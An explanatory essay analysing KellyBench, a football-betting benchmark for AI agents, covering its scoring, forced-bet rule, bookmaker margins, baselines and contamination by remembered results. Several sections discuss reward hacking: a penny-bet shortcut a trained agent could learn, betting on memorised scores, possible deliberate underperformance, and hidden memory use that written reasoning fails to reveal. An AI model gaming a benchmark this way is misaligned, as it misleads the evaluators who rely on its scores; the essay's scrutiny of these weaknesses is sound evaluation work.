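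In principle, a ranking by average ROI favours a gambler who bets everything each time. With the wire that is right 60% of the time, ten all-in bets have an expected ROI of +519%, against +48% for ten Kelly bets. But an average over five seeds probably wouldn't show this advantage, because there is only about a 3% chance that even one seed would win all ten bets. Less extreme overbetting is more likely to benefit from the ranking.

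The published results suggest that averaging log growth instead of ROI makes the two best models look worse but doesn't change their order. Grady and colleagues report ROIs for four of the five Opus 4.6 seeds: +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8% and −44.7%. The average of −11.2% means that the fifth lost about 19%. Averaging the five seeds' log growth and converting it back into a percentage gives a loss of about 14%. For GPT-5.4, the average ROI was −7.9%, with the best seed gaining 34.1% and the worst losing 32.9%. Wherever the other three seeds fell in that range, the same calculation gives a loss of between 10% and 13%, which is still smaller than Opus 4.6's.

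The other three models each had at least one seed that lost its entire bankroll, so average log growth can't distinguish between them. The logarithm of zero is undefined, or minus infinity by convention, and one such seed makes a model's average minus infinity however well its other seeds did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had three seeds that lost everything and one that gained 33.7%. On average log growth, it would tie for last place with GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, whereas average ROI is −66.0% for Gemini, −51.6% for GLM-5 and −89.6% for Kimi. This is a fair practical argument for reporting ROI.

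An infinite penalty for losing everything fits the theory. Thorp notes that a bettor who always stakes less than 100% of their bankroll can never reach exactly zero, provided that bets can be as small as necessary. KellyBench nearly meets that condition, since one Kimi K2.5 seed placed bets of £0.001. A Kelly bettor would risk everything only on a certainty, but six of the 25 seeds ended with nothing.

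Grady and colleagues don't say what reward the environment gives a ruined agent. Training an agent on KellyBench requires a finite number, and the usual remedy would be to treat a ruined agent as if it still had a small amount left. Its total reward for the season would be −5.4 if that amount were £1 and −10.0 if it were a penny. The same question affects the paper's statistical tests, which compare the models' log returns on each matchday. Those tests use only the rank order of the returns, so they could rank a total loss last without giving it a value.

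## Why must agents bet on every matchday?

An agent that never placed a bet would finish the season with its £220 intact and a total reward of zero, which would beat the average of every AI model in the paper. KellyBench therefore requires an agent to place at least one bet before it can use next_matchday, the tool that moves it to the next date. Grady and colleagues introduced this rule so that agents would put effort into their own models instead of abstaining.

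Other benchmarks have given idle agents credit. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a flaw in τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. τ-bench mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, as does ignoring the customer. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

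The idle agent in τ-bench got credit for checking a booking it had never opened, so its score was wrong. In KellyBench, by contrast, a return of 0% is an accurate score for an agent that doesn't bet, and a bettor without an edge can't expect to do better. But an observer can't tell from that score whether the agent ever looked for an edge.

### How the rule fits with the Kelly criterion

KellyBench requires a bet on every matchday, even when there is only one match and no attractive price. A Kelly bettor with no edge would bet nothing. If the odds are right, the required bet loses about 5% of the stake on average, so on such days the rule conflicts with the agent's objective.

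Agents can meet the requirement to bet on every matchday by staking almost nothing. The betting tool accepts any positive stake up to the full bankroll, and Grady and colleagues explicitly allow penny bets as a way to conserve capital. For very small stakes, the expected log growth is roughly the edge times the share of the bankroll staked. A penny is about 0.0045% of £220, so at an edge of −5%, betting one lowers expected log growth by only about 0.000002 compared with not betting.

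Card counters in blackjack have the same problem. They track the cards already dealt to know when the remaining ones favour the player, but they have to keep playing in the meantime. Thorp, who worked out the mathematics of card counting, calls their bets on unfavourable hands "waiting bets" and notes that having to make them is a reason to stake somewhat less than the simple Kelly formula gives. This is less of a problem in KellyBench than in a casino because agents can make their waiting bets as small as they like.

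A large minimum stake would have changed the task. If agents had to bet at least 1% of their bankroll on every matchday, an agent with no edge would lose an average of about 0.05% of its bankroll each time, or about 6% over 120 matchdays, even if it knew it had no edge. These losses would be hard to distinguish from losses caused by bad forecasts.

### What a season of penny bets would cost

Grady and colleagues don't calculate the cost of betting as little as possible, but it can be worked out from the published rules. An agent that bets a penny on each of the 120 matchdays stakes £1.20 in total. If every bet lost, it would lose 0.55% of its £220. With an average loss of 5% per bet, it would lose only about 6p, or 0.03%. On the £100,000 scale of the published results, the worst-case loss is £545 and the expected loss is about £27.

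Even the worst case, a loss of 0.55%, is far better than GPT-5.4's average of −7.9%, the best of any model. It also beats the 4.3% loss of an AI researcher who attempted the season with no betting experience, but not the 5.1% profit of the person with experience of football modelling. Three seeds made a profit and one Opus 4.6 seed lost only 0.3%. The reported averages allow at most one other seed to have lost less than 0.55%, so penny betting would have beaten 20 or 21 of the 25 seeds.

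The rule does little to make agents work. An agent could bet a penny on the home team in the first match of each date, without opening a data file, and finish the season in 240 tool calls. It would rank first among the models. Grady and colleagues describe no seed that did this from the start, perhaps because models respond to an instruction to grow a bankroll by looking for good bets. A model trained on the reward might learn the shortcut, because penny betting earns more than betting on false edges.

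Spending little also limited losses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a December 2026 test of 15 real businesses. The five run by OpenAI's model made no sales but lost only about $89 each, compared with $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. OpenAI's model spent $65 per business on advertising, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

The penny calculation is more useful for interpreting the scores. The rule can cost an agent at most 0.55%, so any further loss comes from money the agent didn't have to stake. In a single seed, that loss may come from bad luck on bets worth making, or from an accident such as a garbled command. But all five models lost far more than 0.55% on average, most likely because they regularly staked money on edges they didn't have.

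This works only if the stakes are tiny. Opus 4.6's betting programs set a minimum of £2 to £5 on each bet, and that minimum often determined the stake. An agent with no edge that bet £2 on every matchday would expect to lose about £12 over the season, or 5.5% of its starting bankroll. Grady and colleagues write that one Kimi K2.5 seed fell from a peak of £374 to £25 through "forced minimum bets". The rule can account for at most £1.20 of that fall, so the seed must have staked far more than the rule required.

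Some of the published bet counts don't fit the rule. GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets per season, although none of its seeds went bankrupt and finishing a season takes at least 120 bets. The human football modeller placed 39. The counts may leave out token bets, or the rule may not have applied to the human. Another Kimi K2.5 seed reportedly went about 18 matchdays without betting before it resumed with stakes of £0.001. Neither explanation covers this case, because the tool as documented would have blocked the seed from advancing without a bet.

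These discrepancies hardly affect the comparison with penny betting. Someone who placed 39 bets skipped at least 81 matchdays. If they skipped exactly 81, betting a penny on each would have cost at most 81p, and the human modeller's profit would have fallen from 5.1% to no lower than 4.7%.

### The seed that switched to pennies

One GPT-5.4 seed came close to the penny strategy, but it made about 160 tool calls before its first bet, mostly to build and test forecasting models. These models used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Their main inputs were each team's recent form and its Elo rating, a running score that rises with wins and falls with losses. The seed tested the models "walk-forward", training them on earlier matches and checking them on later ones, as in real betting.

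In this seed, the agent's model had a log loss of 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971. A forecaster who gave each of the three results a one-in-three chance would score 1.099. The model was nearly as accurate as the bookmakers, but not accurate enough to make money after their margin. The agent concluded that it couldn't beat the closing odds, and it bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays, or about 72 of the 120.

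Those bets can't have cost more than 72p. Grady and colleagues don't report the seed's final return separately, but it was neither GPT-5.4's best seed nor its worst, and the other three lost 13.6% on average. If this one lost a similar amount, nearly all of the loss came from its larger bets. According to the paper's main text, the penny bets last for the rest of the season, which would put the switch at around matchday 48.

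Grady and colleagues seem ambivalent about this seed. They write in their main results that the switch showed "situational awareness", but they list it among GPT-5.4's characteristic failures in a summary table and remark elsewhere that it preserved capital "at the cost of any upside".

There is a strong case for calling this good judgement. The seed measured its forecasts against the odds, found no advantage and cut its stakes to almost nothing, as the Kelly criterion recommends. In a game that favours the bookmaker, betting the minimum minimises the expected loss. Thorp calls always betting the minimum "unattractive" because it minimises the expected gain as well as the risk of ruin, but he is describing a game that favours the bettor. Another GPT-5.4 seed shows the danger of carrying on. It wrote a program that tracked the returns of four betting rules and switched to whichever had done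 best so far. It lost 32.9%, even though Grady and colleagues call it the most strategically sophisticated of the GPT-5.4 seeds.

One reason to say the seed gave up is that its evidence didn't rule out an edge. A model can be slightly less accurate than the market overall and still contain information that the odds miss, and fitting the weights in Benter's blend is one way to test for this. The gap of 0.003 could also be due to luck, although a bettor should want positive evidence of an edge before risking money. The seed also had more than half the season left, with new results after every matchday and a large set of player data to explore.

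The seed was probably right to cut its stakes, but if it also stopped looking for an edge, that was a mistake. Penny bets would have given it time to build new models and compare them with the odds while risking almost no money, and it could have raised its stakes only if one of them showed an edge. The paper describes no such attempt. The final bankroll doesn't show whether the seed kept looking, because an agent that searched and found nothing would finish with the same amount as one that stopped.

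### What happens after ruin

An agent that loses its whole bankroll can't place the bet it needs to advance to the next matchday, because every stake must be above zero and no larger than the bankroll. It can't reach the end of the season either, because the environment ends the season only after the last matchday settles. The published tool descriptions make no exception for bankruptcy.

One Gemini 3.1 Pro seed got stuck in this way. Agents usually bet only when their model shows an expected profit above some threshold, but this seed deliberately lowered its threshold to −10%. It would therefore accept a bet even if its model predicted an average loss of 10p per £1 staked. If the odds are right, nearly every bet loses only about 5p per £1 on average, so this threshold rules out very few. Grady and colleagues don't say why the seed lowered it. The requirement to bet on every matchday may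 have played a part, although a one-penny bet would have met it.

After going bankrupt, the seed alternated between checking the day's fixtures and its balance for 3,500 lines of its log. A sensible agent would have recognised that the run was over and stopped, but the design was also at fault because it gave the seed no way to finish the season. A bankrupt GLM-5 seed lasted until matchday 76, with 44 matchdays left that it couldn't play. Ending the run automatically when the bankroll reaches zero would fix the problem without changing any agent's financial result.

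## How hard are the odds to beat?

KellyBench uses ordinary bookmakers' odds, which are hard for an agent to beat for two reasons. They include a margin of about 5.3%, and they are already good forecasts. Their accuracy depends partly on when the bookmakers offered them. Grady and colleagues describe them as closing odds, but the documentation of the most likely data source leaves some doubt about that.

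### Which odds do agents see?

The tool that displays the fixtures looks for Bet365's odds first, then Gamebookers', then Interwetten's. The paper doesn't name the supplier of its match data, but the most likely one is Football-Data, a website that publishes football results and odds. DataHub's *English Premier League (football)*, a copy of the site's Premier League files, begins in 1993–94. Half-time scores, and later match statistics, first appear in it in the same seasons as in KellyBench's match data. Football-Data's list of abbreviations also includes all three bookmakers.

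Football-Data publishes both standard and closing odds. According to *Notes for Football Data*, the guide to its files, the site collects the standard odds on Friday afternoons for weekend matches and on Tuesday afternoons for midweek ones. The closing odds are in separate columns with an extra "C" in their names. Baselight's *Soccer (football) Bet*, a copy of the data up to 2023, includes the same explanation. If General Reasoning used the standard Bet365 columns, its "closing" odds for a Sunday match would be about two days old at kickoff.

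Grady and colleagues don't say which columns they used. The inclusion of Gamebookers weakly suggests that they used the standard ones. Soccerdata's *Match History*, the documentation of a tool for downloading such files, lists closing odds for Bet365 and Interwetten but no standard odds for Gamebookers, so the builders may have chosen their fallback order with older files in mind. Anyone with the 2023–24 file could probably settle the question by comparing both sets of Bet365 odds for Burnley against Manchester City with those in the paper.

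The difference between early odds and odds at kickoff can matter. DataSquad, a site with data-analysis lessons, reproduces the record of one match in which Bet365's odds on under 2.5 goals fell from 2.75 to 2.63 by kickoff. Someone who bet early would have received 4.6% more for a win, nearly as much as the bookmaker's margin. Bet365's odds on the result of the same match didn't change.

Closing odds are generally harder to beat than earlier odds because, as *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) explains, they also reflect new information from bettors. If KellyBench uses the earlier odds, the task is somewhat easier than its makers say. The agents' lack of lineup news would also matter much less, since the bookmakers wouldn't have had the lineups either.

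*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which tests language models on football forecasts, documents its closing odds more carefully. For each kickoff time at the World Cup, it requested the latest available odds from at least one second before the start. It then combined the odds of 15 to 25 bookmakers per match and removed their margins.

### What the margin costs

Grady and colleagues considered bookmakers' odds with overrounds between 2% and 7%, and write that they took "middle of the line odds" at 5.3%. The tool follows a fixed order of bookmakers, although that phrase suggests a choice made by comparing margins, so 5.3% is probably Bet365's usual margin.

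Suppose the market's rescaled probability for a home win is 40%. Without a margin, the odds would be 1/0.40, or 2.50. With an overround of 5.3%, they are 2.50/1.053, or about 2.37, so the true probability must be above 42.1% for a bettor to profit on average. The table shows how these figures change with the margin, and what a bettor would earn if the true probability were 42%.

| Overround | Odds | Break-even probability | Expected return at a true chance of 42% |
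|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 40.0% | +5.0% |
| 2% | 2.45 | 40.8% | +2.9% |
| 5.3% | 2.37 | 42.1% | −0.3% |
| 7% | 2.34 | 42.8% | −1.9% |

A bettor who correctly spots a two-percentage-point error in the market makes money at the cheapest bookmaker but loses money in KellyBench.

Real bettors can reduce the margin by choosing the bookmaker with the best odds. In DataSquad's record, the overround on the match result was 5.7% at Bet365's closing odds and 2.8% at those of Pinnacle, another bookmaker. The best closing odds from any bookmaker were 1.22 for a home win, 8.4 for a draw and 19.0 for an away win. Their implied probabilities add up to 99.1%, so a bettor who could get all three prices at once could have guaranteed a profit of about 0.9%. Agents in KellyBench can't choose between bookmakers, because the fixture list gives a single price for each outcome.

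### Exchanges and Asian handicaps

A betting exchange is a marketplace where customers bet against each other, with one backing a result and another accepting the bet. The exchange usually charges a commission on winnings instead of building a margin into the odds. If the fair odds are 2.50 and the commission is 2%, a winning £1 bet makes a profit of £1.47 instead of £1.50, and the break-even probability is 40.5%.

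Exchange odds are cheaper to bet at than bookmakers' odds, but they also tend to be better forecasts. *Efficient Market Dynamics* (2024) reviews several studies that found them more accurate, including one that compared football odds from the exchange Betfair with those of Ladbrokes and William Hill. It also cites a study that found exchange odds don't fully reflect new information and may overstate home teams' chances. The lower margin would probably help an agent with a small edge, though the agent might find fewer edges.

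Grady and colleagues chose bookmakers' odds because more public data exist for them, and they intend to use exchange odds in a future version. Some exchange data are already available. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) uses free minute-by-minute prices from the Betfair exchange for four Premier League seasons, including 2023–24. But these are the last prices at which customers traded, and some are unrepresentative, mostly around goals and red cards or late in a match. The study replaced 110 such prices in the 2024–25 season alone. Prices from just before kickoff should have fewer of these problems, so exchange odds for the test season look feasible, but giving agents two decades of them for backtesting would be harder.

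In an Asian handicap, the bookmaker adjusts the score before settling the bet. With a handicap of −1.5 on the home team, a bet on that team pays out only if it wins by at least two goals. If the handicap is −2, a win by three or more goals pays out and a win by exactly two returns the stake. The right handicap turns an uneven match into a nearly even bet with two sides, and the bookmaker's margin is often smaller than on the match result. In DataSquad's record, Bet365's odds with a handicap of −2 were 1.88 and 2.02, an overround of 2.7%, less than half its margin on the match result.

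The Asian handicap market is attractive to professionals, but KellyBench leaves it out. Its builders cite simplicity and a shortage of public data. Simplicity is the more convincing reason, since KellyBench already gives agents past Asian handicap odds from several bookmakers.

### How good are the bookmakers' forecasts?

Economists call a betting market efficient if its odds reflect all the available information, so that no systematic strategy makes money. *Integrity at Stake* (2026) explains that a bookmaker's odds might fall short of this because bookmakers also consider how they expect customers to bet. A popular team's odds can therefore be lower than its chances justify. But because of the bookmaker's margin, Premier League odds could be slightly wrong on most matches and still be unbeatable.

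Log loss gives a sense of how large the margin is. In the test by the GPT-5.4 seed that later switched to penny bets, the market's log loss was 0.128 lower than that of blind guessing, which measures how much the bookmakers' knowledge of the teams improved their forecasts. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proves that a gap in log loss converts directly into a ratio of payouts at fair odds, so the margin can be put on the same scale, where it equals 0.052. To break even, a bettor who spread money over every result would have to improve on the bookmakers by two-fifths as much as the bookmakers improve on blind guessing. A selective bettor could break even with a smaller improvement by skipping every match on which the odds look about right.

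Recent evidence on whether statistical models can beat the odds is mixed. *Data-Driven Decision Making in Sports Betting* (Bao, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested seven kinds of model on more than 5,000 Premier League matches from 2010 to 2025. The best were random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees. They matched or beat the bookmakers on the ranked probability score, a measure of forecast error that treats a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. The thesis also reports profits in backtests.

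Matching the bookmakers is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' possible inputs included the probabilities implied by the bookmakers' odds. Bao also compared five betting strategies, and the best of five on past data will usually look more profitable than it is. The strategy with the highest return avoided very high and very low odds and bet against home teams. Bao then retrained the models season by season from 2018 to 2024, which is closer to what an agent in KellyBench has to do.

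Grady and colleagues tested a procedure for choosing features, the inputs to a forecasting model. The procedure kept adding features that improved forecasts on one set of matches, but none of them helped on later matches. The researchers partly blame the pandemic seasons, which made recent data unusual.

The strongest evidence that bettors can win comes from *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017). Its strategy used the average odds across many bookmakers as the forecast, without a model of football, and bet when one bookmaker offered clearly more. This made a profit over ten years of past closing odds, six months of minute-by-minute odds, and then five months of betting with real money. The bookmakers responded by discriminating against the winning accounts.

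Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues describe the same practice in *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*. They find that differences between football bookmakers' odds create guaranteed profits, as in DataSquad's example, but that bookmakers stop informed bettors from collecting them. The bookmakers that change their odds least often are the ones that restrict such customers.

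KellyBench is easier than real betting in that it never refuses a winning customer. But it rules out the 2017 strategy, which depends on having several bookmakers to choose from. An agent has to find a mistake in one bookmaker's odds without seeing what the others are offering that day.

### Simple and human baselines

To find out whether anyone could beat these odds, Grady and colleagues tried two simple strategies and asked two people to attempt the season. Their table of results covers three of the four:

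| Baseline | Bets | Return | Models with a worse average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human quant | 39 | +5.1% | 5 of 5 |
| AI researcher | 140 | −4.3% | 5 of 5 |
| Dixon-Coles | 249 | −15.4% | 3 of 5 |

The fourth baseline always stakes 5% of its bankroll on the favourite. Grady and colleagues plot its bankroll but leave it out of the table. If bets on favourites lose 5% of the stake on average, each bet loses an average of 0.25% of the bankroll, and the expected loss over 380 bets is about 60%. Bookmakers may take less of their margin from favourites, but even an average loss of 3% of the stake would mean losing more than 40% of the bankroll over the season.

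Dixon-Coles is a model of football scores that Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published in 1997. It gives each team an attack rating and a defence rating, where a high defence rating means that the team concedes a lot. The expected goals for each side are

home goals = home attack × away defence × home advantage

away goals = away attack × home defence

The model then uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of fairly rare events. If a team is expected to score λ goals, its chance of scoring exactly k is e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!. Suppose the model expects 1.6 goals for the home team and 1.1 for the away team. The home team has a 32.3% chance of scoring once and the away team has a 33.3% chance of not scoring. Multiplying these gives a 10.8% chance of a 1–0 win. Adding up the chances of the scores that produce each result gives 49% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 26% for an away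 win. The same method gives a 51% chance of over 2.5 goals, so one model covers both of KellyBench's markets.

Dixon and Coles made two changes to this basic scheme. Real matches end 0–0 or 1–1 more often than the Poisson formula predicts, so they raised the chances of those scores and lowered those of 1–0 and 0–1. A correction of typical size (−0.1 in their notation) raises the chance of a draw in the example from 24.9% to 27.3%. That is a relative increase of nearly 10%, which is larger than the bookmaker's margin, so the correction can decide whether a draw looks worth backing. It may have hurt in 2023–24, when unusually few matches were drawn.

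The second change gives recent matches more weight. For example, if the weight halves every year, a match from two years ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. Grady and colleagues consider this outdated because newer models use Bayesian methods to estimate how each team's strength changes, instead of just discounting old results. Opus 4.6 nevertheless used Dixon-Coles models more often when it had the library of research papers.

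Grady and colleagues write at one point that the Dixon-Coles baseline outperformed all the models, but their table shows that it beat three of the five. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost less than the baseline on average, at 7.9% and 11.2%. It is still striking that a model from 1997 did better than GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Grady and colleagues don't describe the baseline's staking rule or how it rated promoted teams, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from its forecasts.

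The AI researcher, who had five years' experience of deep learning but none of betting, spent a week building a model and lost 4.3%. That result doesn't suggest an edge, because a bettor without one, who loses 5% of each stake on average, would expect to lose that much after 140 bets of about £1.34 each. The researcher still did better than every AI model did on average, but modest stakes alone could explain that.

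The human quant had two years' experience building football models and a week for the task, and spent most of the effort on testing. The quant designed about 260 features, tested them at strict significance levels with a correction for the number tried, and kept fewer than 10. The correction matters because, at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 of 260 useless features would pass by luck. Even so, several features that had worked for a few seasons failed in the final backtest. The quant called the margin "very unforgiving" and placed 39 bets out of as many as 1,900 available.

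Those bets made a profit of about £11, or 5.1% of the £220 bankroll. If a single winning £5 bet at odds of 2.37 had lost, the profit would have disappeared. Even if the forecasts from the quant's model were right, the 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall.

With a useless model, the quant could still easily have made a profit. Someone who places 39 equal bets at odds of 2.37, each with a true chance of 40%, needs at least 17 winners to make a profit, which happens about 38% of the time. A profit was therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with a good model as with a useless one. The quant's real bets must have varied in odds and perhaps in size, but that variation is unlikely to make 39 bets strong evidence.

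The profit may also partly reflect hindsight. Grady and colleagues don't say whether the final backtest included the 2023–24 season. If it did, and the quant dropped features because they failed in that season, some of the profit came from choosing a model that suited it.

KellyBench can be beaten in the narrow sense of making a profit over a season, which a human and three of the AI seeds did. Nobody has yet shown an edge that would last. The human results better support the more modest claim that careful testing and few bets are enough to avoid the heavy losses most of the models suffered.

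## Can agents use match results they remember?

An agent could also profit in KellyBench by remembering what happened. A language model's training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. All five models in the paper have cutoffs after the end of the 2023–24 season, so their training text probably included match results, the final league table and movements in the odds, as Grady and colleagues acknowledge. Although KellyBench can keep later files off an agent's computer, it can't remove what the model has already learned.

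Even one remembered score would be valuable. An agent that knew Manchester City would win the opening match 3–0 could have staked all £220 on over 2.5 goals at odds of 1.67 and ended the day with £367.40. That 67% gain is almost twice what the best of the 25 seeds made in the whole season.

### Where the knowledge could come from

Grady and colleagues identify three ways future information could reach an agent: remembered results, remembered facts about the season, and the internet. Their example of a remembered fact is that Leicester City won the league in 2015–16. An agent replaying that season could profit by backing Leicester every week, without remembering any single result. In 2023–24, an agent might remember that all three promoted clubs were relegated, and bet against them from August.

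The use of more general remembered facts would be harder to spot. The season had unusually many goals, which makes draws rarer. Grady and colleagues point out that an agent that knew this could leave out the extra weight football models normally give to draws. Every bet would still follow from the agent's model, and the omission would look like an ordinary modelling choice.

In most seeds, the forecasts come from a program that the agent trained on the supplied files. The language model's memory can still affect the bets when the agent designs the program and when it decides whether to follow the program's output.

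### The safeguards

The internet is the easiest source of match results to block. Grady and colleagues say they block network access on the agent's computer. The tool that runs the agent's commands also rejects any that match common ways of connecting to the web, and an agent that makes three such attempts is disqualified and loses its bankroll. The paper reports no disqualifications. The filter would be weak by itself, because it catches only the patterns its builders thought of. Blocking the computer's network access is much safer, but the paper describes only the filter in detail.

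KellyBench relies on instructions to keep agents from using match results they remember. Agents must follow a rules-based strategy and must not bet on intuition. Grady and colleagues compare this to a human analyst, who also knows how past seasons turned out and has to avoid building that knowledge into a backtest. The environment warns agents that if they disobey, they will be banned from betting and lose their bankroll.

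It is less clear who would enforce the threat of disqualification. The paper describes no automatic check on whether an agent's bets follow its rules. It advises independent evaluators to audit the transcripts and disqualify agents that disregard the instruction. They would have a lot to read, since a season produces between 100,000 and 1.7 million tokens of distinct text, or about 75,000 to 1.3 million words.

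Auditors could also rerun an agent's program for each matchday and list every bet that the program recommended but the agent skipped. If the skipped bets did much worse than the ones the agent placed, memory would be one possible explanation, whatever reasons the agent gave. This check would miss any memory that had shaped the program from the start.

For training runs, developers can add a second language model as a judge, which penalises an agent for departing from a rules-based strategy. General Reasoning leaves the judge off by default. That is a questionable choice, because an agent that bets on a remembered result earns a higher reward, so training would reinforce the habit. The three training seasons are older than the test season, so agents are more likely to remember their results. But a judge that reads only the agent's explanations could also teach it to give better explanations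 for the same bets.

### GPT-5.4 and the Burnley score

At least one agent remembered a result. In one transcript, GPT-5.4 wrote, "I know the actual result of Burnley vs Man City was 0-3 away". It noted that this suggested betting on an away win and on over 2.5 goals, both of which would have won. It then wrote that it had to base its decisions on a reliable model, and followed its statistical model's recommendations instead.

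This is good evidence that the instruction can work, because GPT-5.4 remembered the exact score, recognised its value and didn't use it. But it also shows that at least one model remembers individual scores from the test season. Grady and colleagues don't say how many other results the models could recall. They could find out fairly easily by asking each model, without any tools, for the scores of all 380 matches and comparing its answers with guesses based on the odds. A model that did no better than the guesses would have little remembered information to use, at least about single matches.

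### Did memory affect the results?

Grady and colleagues think the agents didn't use remembered results. They saw agents complying with the instruction not to, and they argue that an agent that did so would have to keep changing its rules to fit the next match. The agents in KellyBench rarely changed their rules. They also lost money, and their strategies were crude compared with those of human experts, which makes an elaborate hidden plan unlikely. Grady and colleagues consider it unlikely that an agent was losing on purpose, given how developers train current models, but they can't rule it out.

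The losses rule out heavy use of memory, since a few remembered scores would have made an agent rich, but memory could still have helped a little. An agent that makes 200 bets, each worth 2% of its bankroll, and loses 10% of each stake on average should expect to lose about 33% over the season. If vague memories steered it towards better bets and gave it six more winners at odds of 2.37, its expected loss would shrink to about 11%, the same as Opus 4.6's average. The final bankroll alone would not be enough to detect this kind of cheating.

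The lack of change is also weaker evidence than it seems. It suggests that an agent isn't picking its rules match by match, but an agent that chose a strategy in August to suit the whole season would never need to change it. The argument applies least to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which lost the least and adapted the most.

Grady and colleagues judged from transcripts that the agents appeared to comply, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The study tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions, some settled before every model's knowledge cutoff and the rest after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only what they could have known before 2023. If the models had obeyed, they should have done about equally well on both groups of questions, but the instruction closed only 48% of the performance gap.

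The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have known the answers to, so DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions most likely came from memory.

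The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the explanations contained no reference to anything after the permitted date, but those models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). The absence of such references is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't used what it knows.

KellyBench is better protected than the setup Li and colleagues tested. Their models gave the probabilities themselves, so anything they remembered could affect the answer directly. In KellyBench, the agent only has to let a program make the forecast, which is easier than forgetting a score, and an auditor can rerun the program. But the agent still chooses the program's design, where the influence of a memory would be hardest to see.

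The agents' bets are probably the best evidence that memory played little part. Opus 4.6 backed Burnley against Manchester City. The Kimi K2.5 seed with the supposed 233% edge on Sheffield United was betting on a team that finished bottom. Agents that remembered the season should have avoided promoted clubs, but many kept judging bets on them to be good value. All five models' forecasts were also less accurate on average than the market's on the bets they placed. Memory is therefore unlikely to have saved any of the models from much larger losses, although it could have helped in individual seeds.

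The two people who attempted the season may also have benefited from remembering results. Someone who builds football models for a living would probably remember who won the league, and the paper doesn't say how the human quant dealt with that.

All of this reasoning depends on agents losing money. If a new model made a 50% profit on the 2023–24 season, Grady and colleagues would have to work out whether it had forecast the results or remembered them.

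### Newer seasons and live tests

One solution is to replay events that the models can't have read about. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects language models' forecasts, uses only questions dated after its models' training cutoffs. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a forecasting model and then tested it on events from May to August 2025. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayed events by Ye, Wang and colleagues, takes its test questions from a prediction market, and all of them opened and closed between March and May 2026.

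Replays that include news also depend on article dates, which aren't always accurate. In the news collection used for *The Corroboration Illusion*, publication dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, so the study relied on the date when a web crawler collected each article.

A developer's stated cutoff isn't a reliable limit either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after it, and recommends using the model's release date instead. By that standard, none of the five models in the paper could remember results from the 2026–27 Premier League season, since all were available before it began. Models released after that nine-month season ends, however, may have its results in their training data.

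In a live test, agents bet before the matches take place, so there are no results to remember. Several groups ran such tests at the 2026 World Cup. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian et al., 2026) asked six models for predictions before each of the 104 matches and let them search the web. The models usually picked the bookmakers' favourite and got 63.9% of match outcomes right, about the same as if they had always picked it. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026) gave four models a virtual $100 to bet on each match. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) is a third test, designed so that others can reuse it for future leagues and cups.

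A live KellyBench could also let agents search the web, which would give them the lineup news they now lack. But researchers would wait nine months for a result. A model released in January would miss half the season, and researchers couldn't run it on those matches later under the same conditions. Ye and colleagues make the same objection to live tests in general, and add that the wait makes live tests impractical for training. Developers would still need replays to train agents, even if the published scores came from live seasons.

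General Reasoning plans a live version, but the paper gives two different conditions for launching it. Grady and colleagues say in one place that they will launch it as soon as models start to perform well, and in another that they will do so when they detect signs of reward hacking, meaning that agents are raising their scores by illegitimate means such as remembering match results. Performance is the safer trigger, because General Reasoning can see scores rise even if it can't see how agents raised them. It doesn't appear to have released a live version by early December 2026.

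General Reasoning has good reason to start live testing before either condition is met. If the same models played both a live season and the 2023–24 replay, a much better result on the replay would raise the suspicion that a model had remembered match results, although with only one season of each, the difference could easily be luck. If General Reasoning waits until a model makes a profit, it will have no live results from earlier models to compare it with.

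## What can a few runs of one season show?

A replay avoids the nine-month wait of a live test, but one seed of a model like GPT-5.4 still costs about $2,000 to run. Grady and colleagues cite this expense as a reason for starting with a single season, and their main results come from 25 runs of that season.

### How General Reasoning ran the models

KellyBench follows the Open Reward Standard, General Reasoning's format for connecting language models to environments. Models already use tools through function calling, where the model writes a tool's name and inputs, and software runs the tool and returns the result. According to AI Engineer, the standard keeps this method and adds rewards, a signal that the episode has ended, and a fixed split of tasks into training and test sets. For example, when an agent calls next_matchday, the environment returns the settled bets and the day's reward.

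An agent also needs a harness, the software that runs the model, passes on its tool calls and manages its limited context. General Reasoning used *Firehorse*, its own open-source library of five harnesses. Three are based on coding tools from AI companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The other two, ReAct and ReSum, work with models from any of the main providers. The main results all use ReSum, the library's default.

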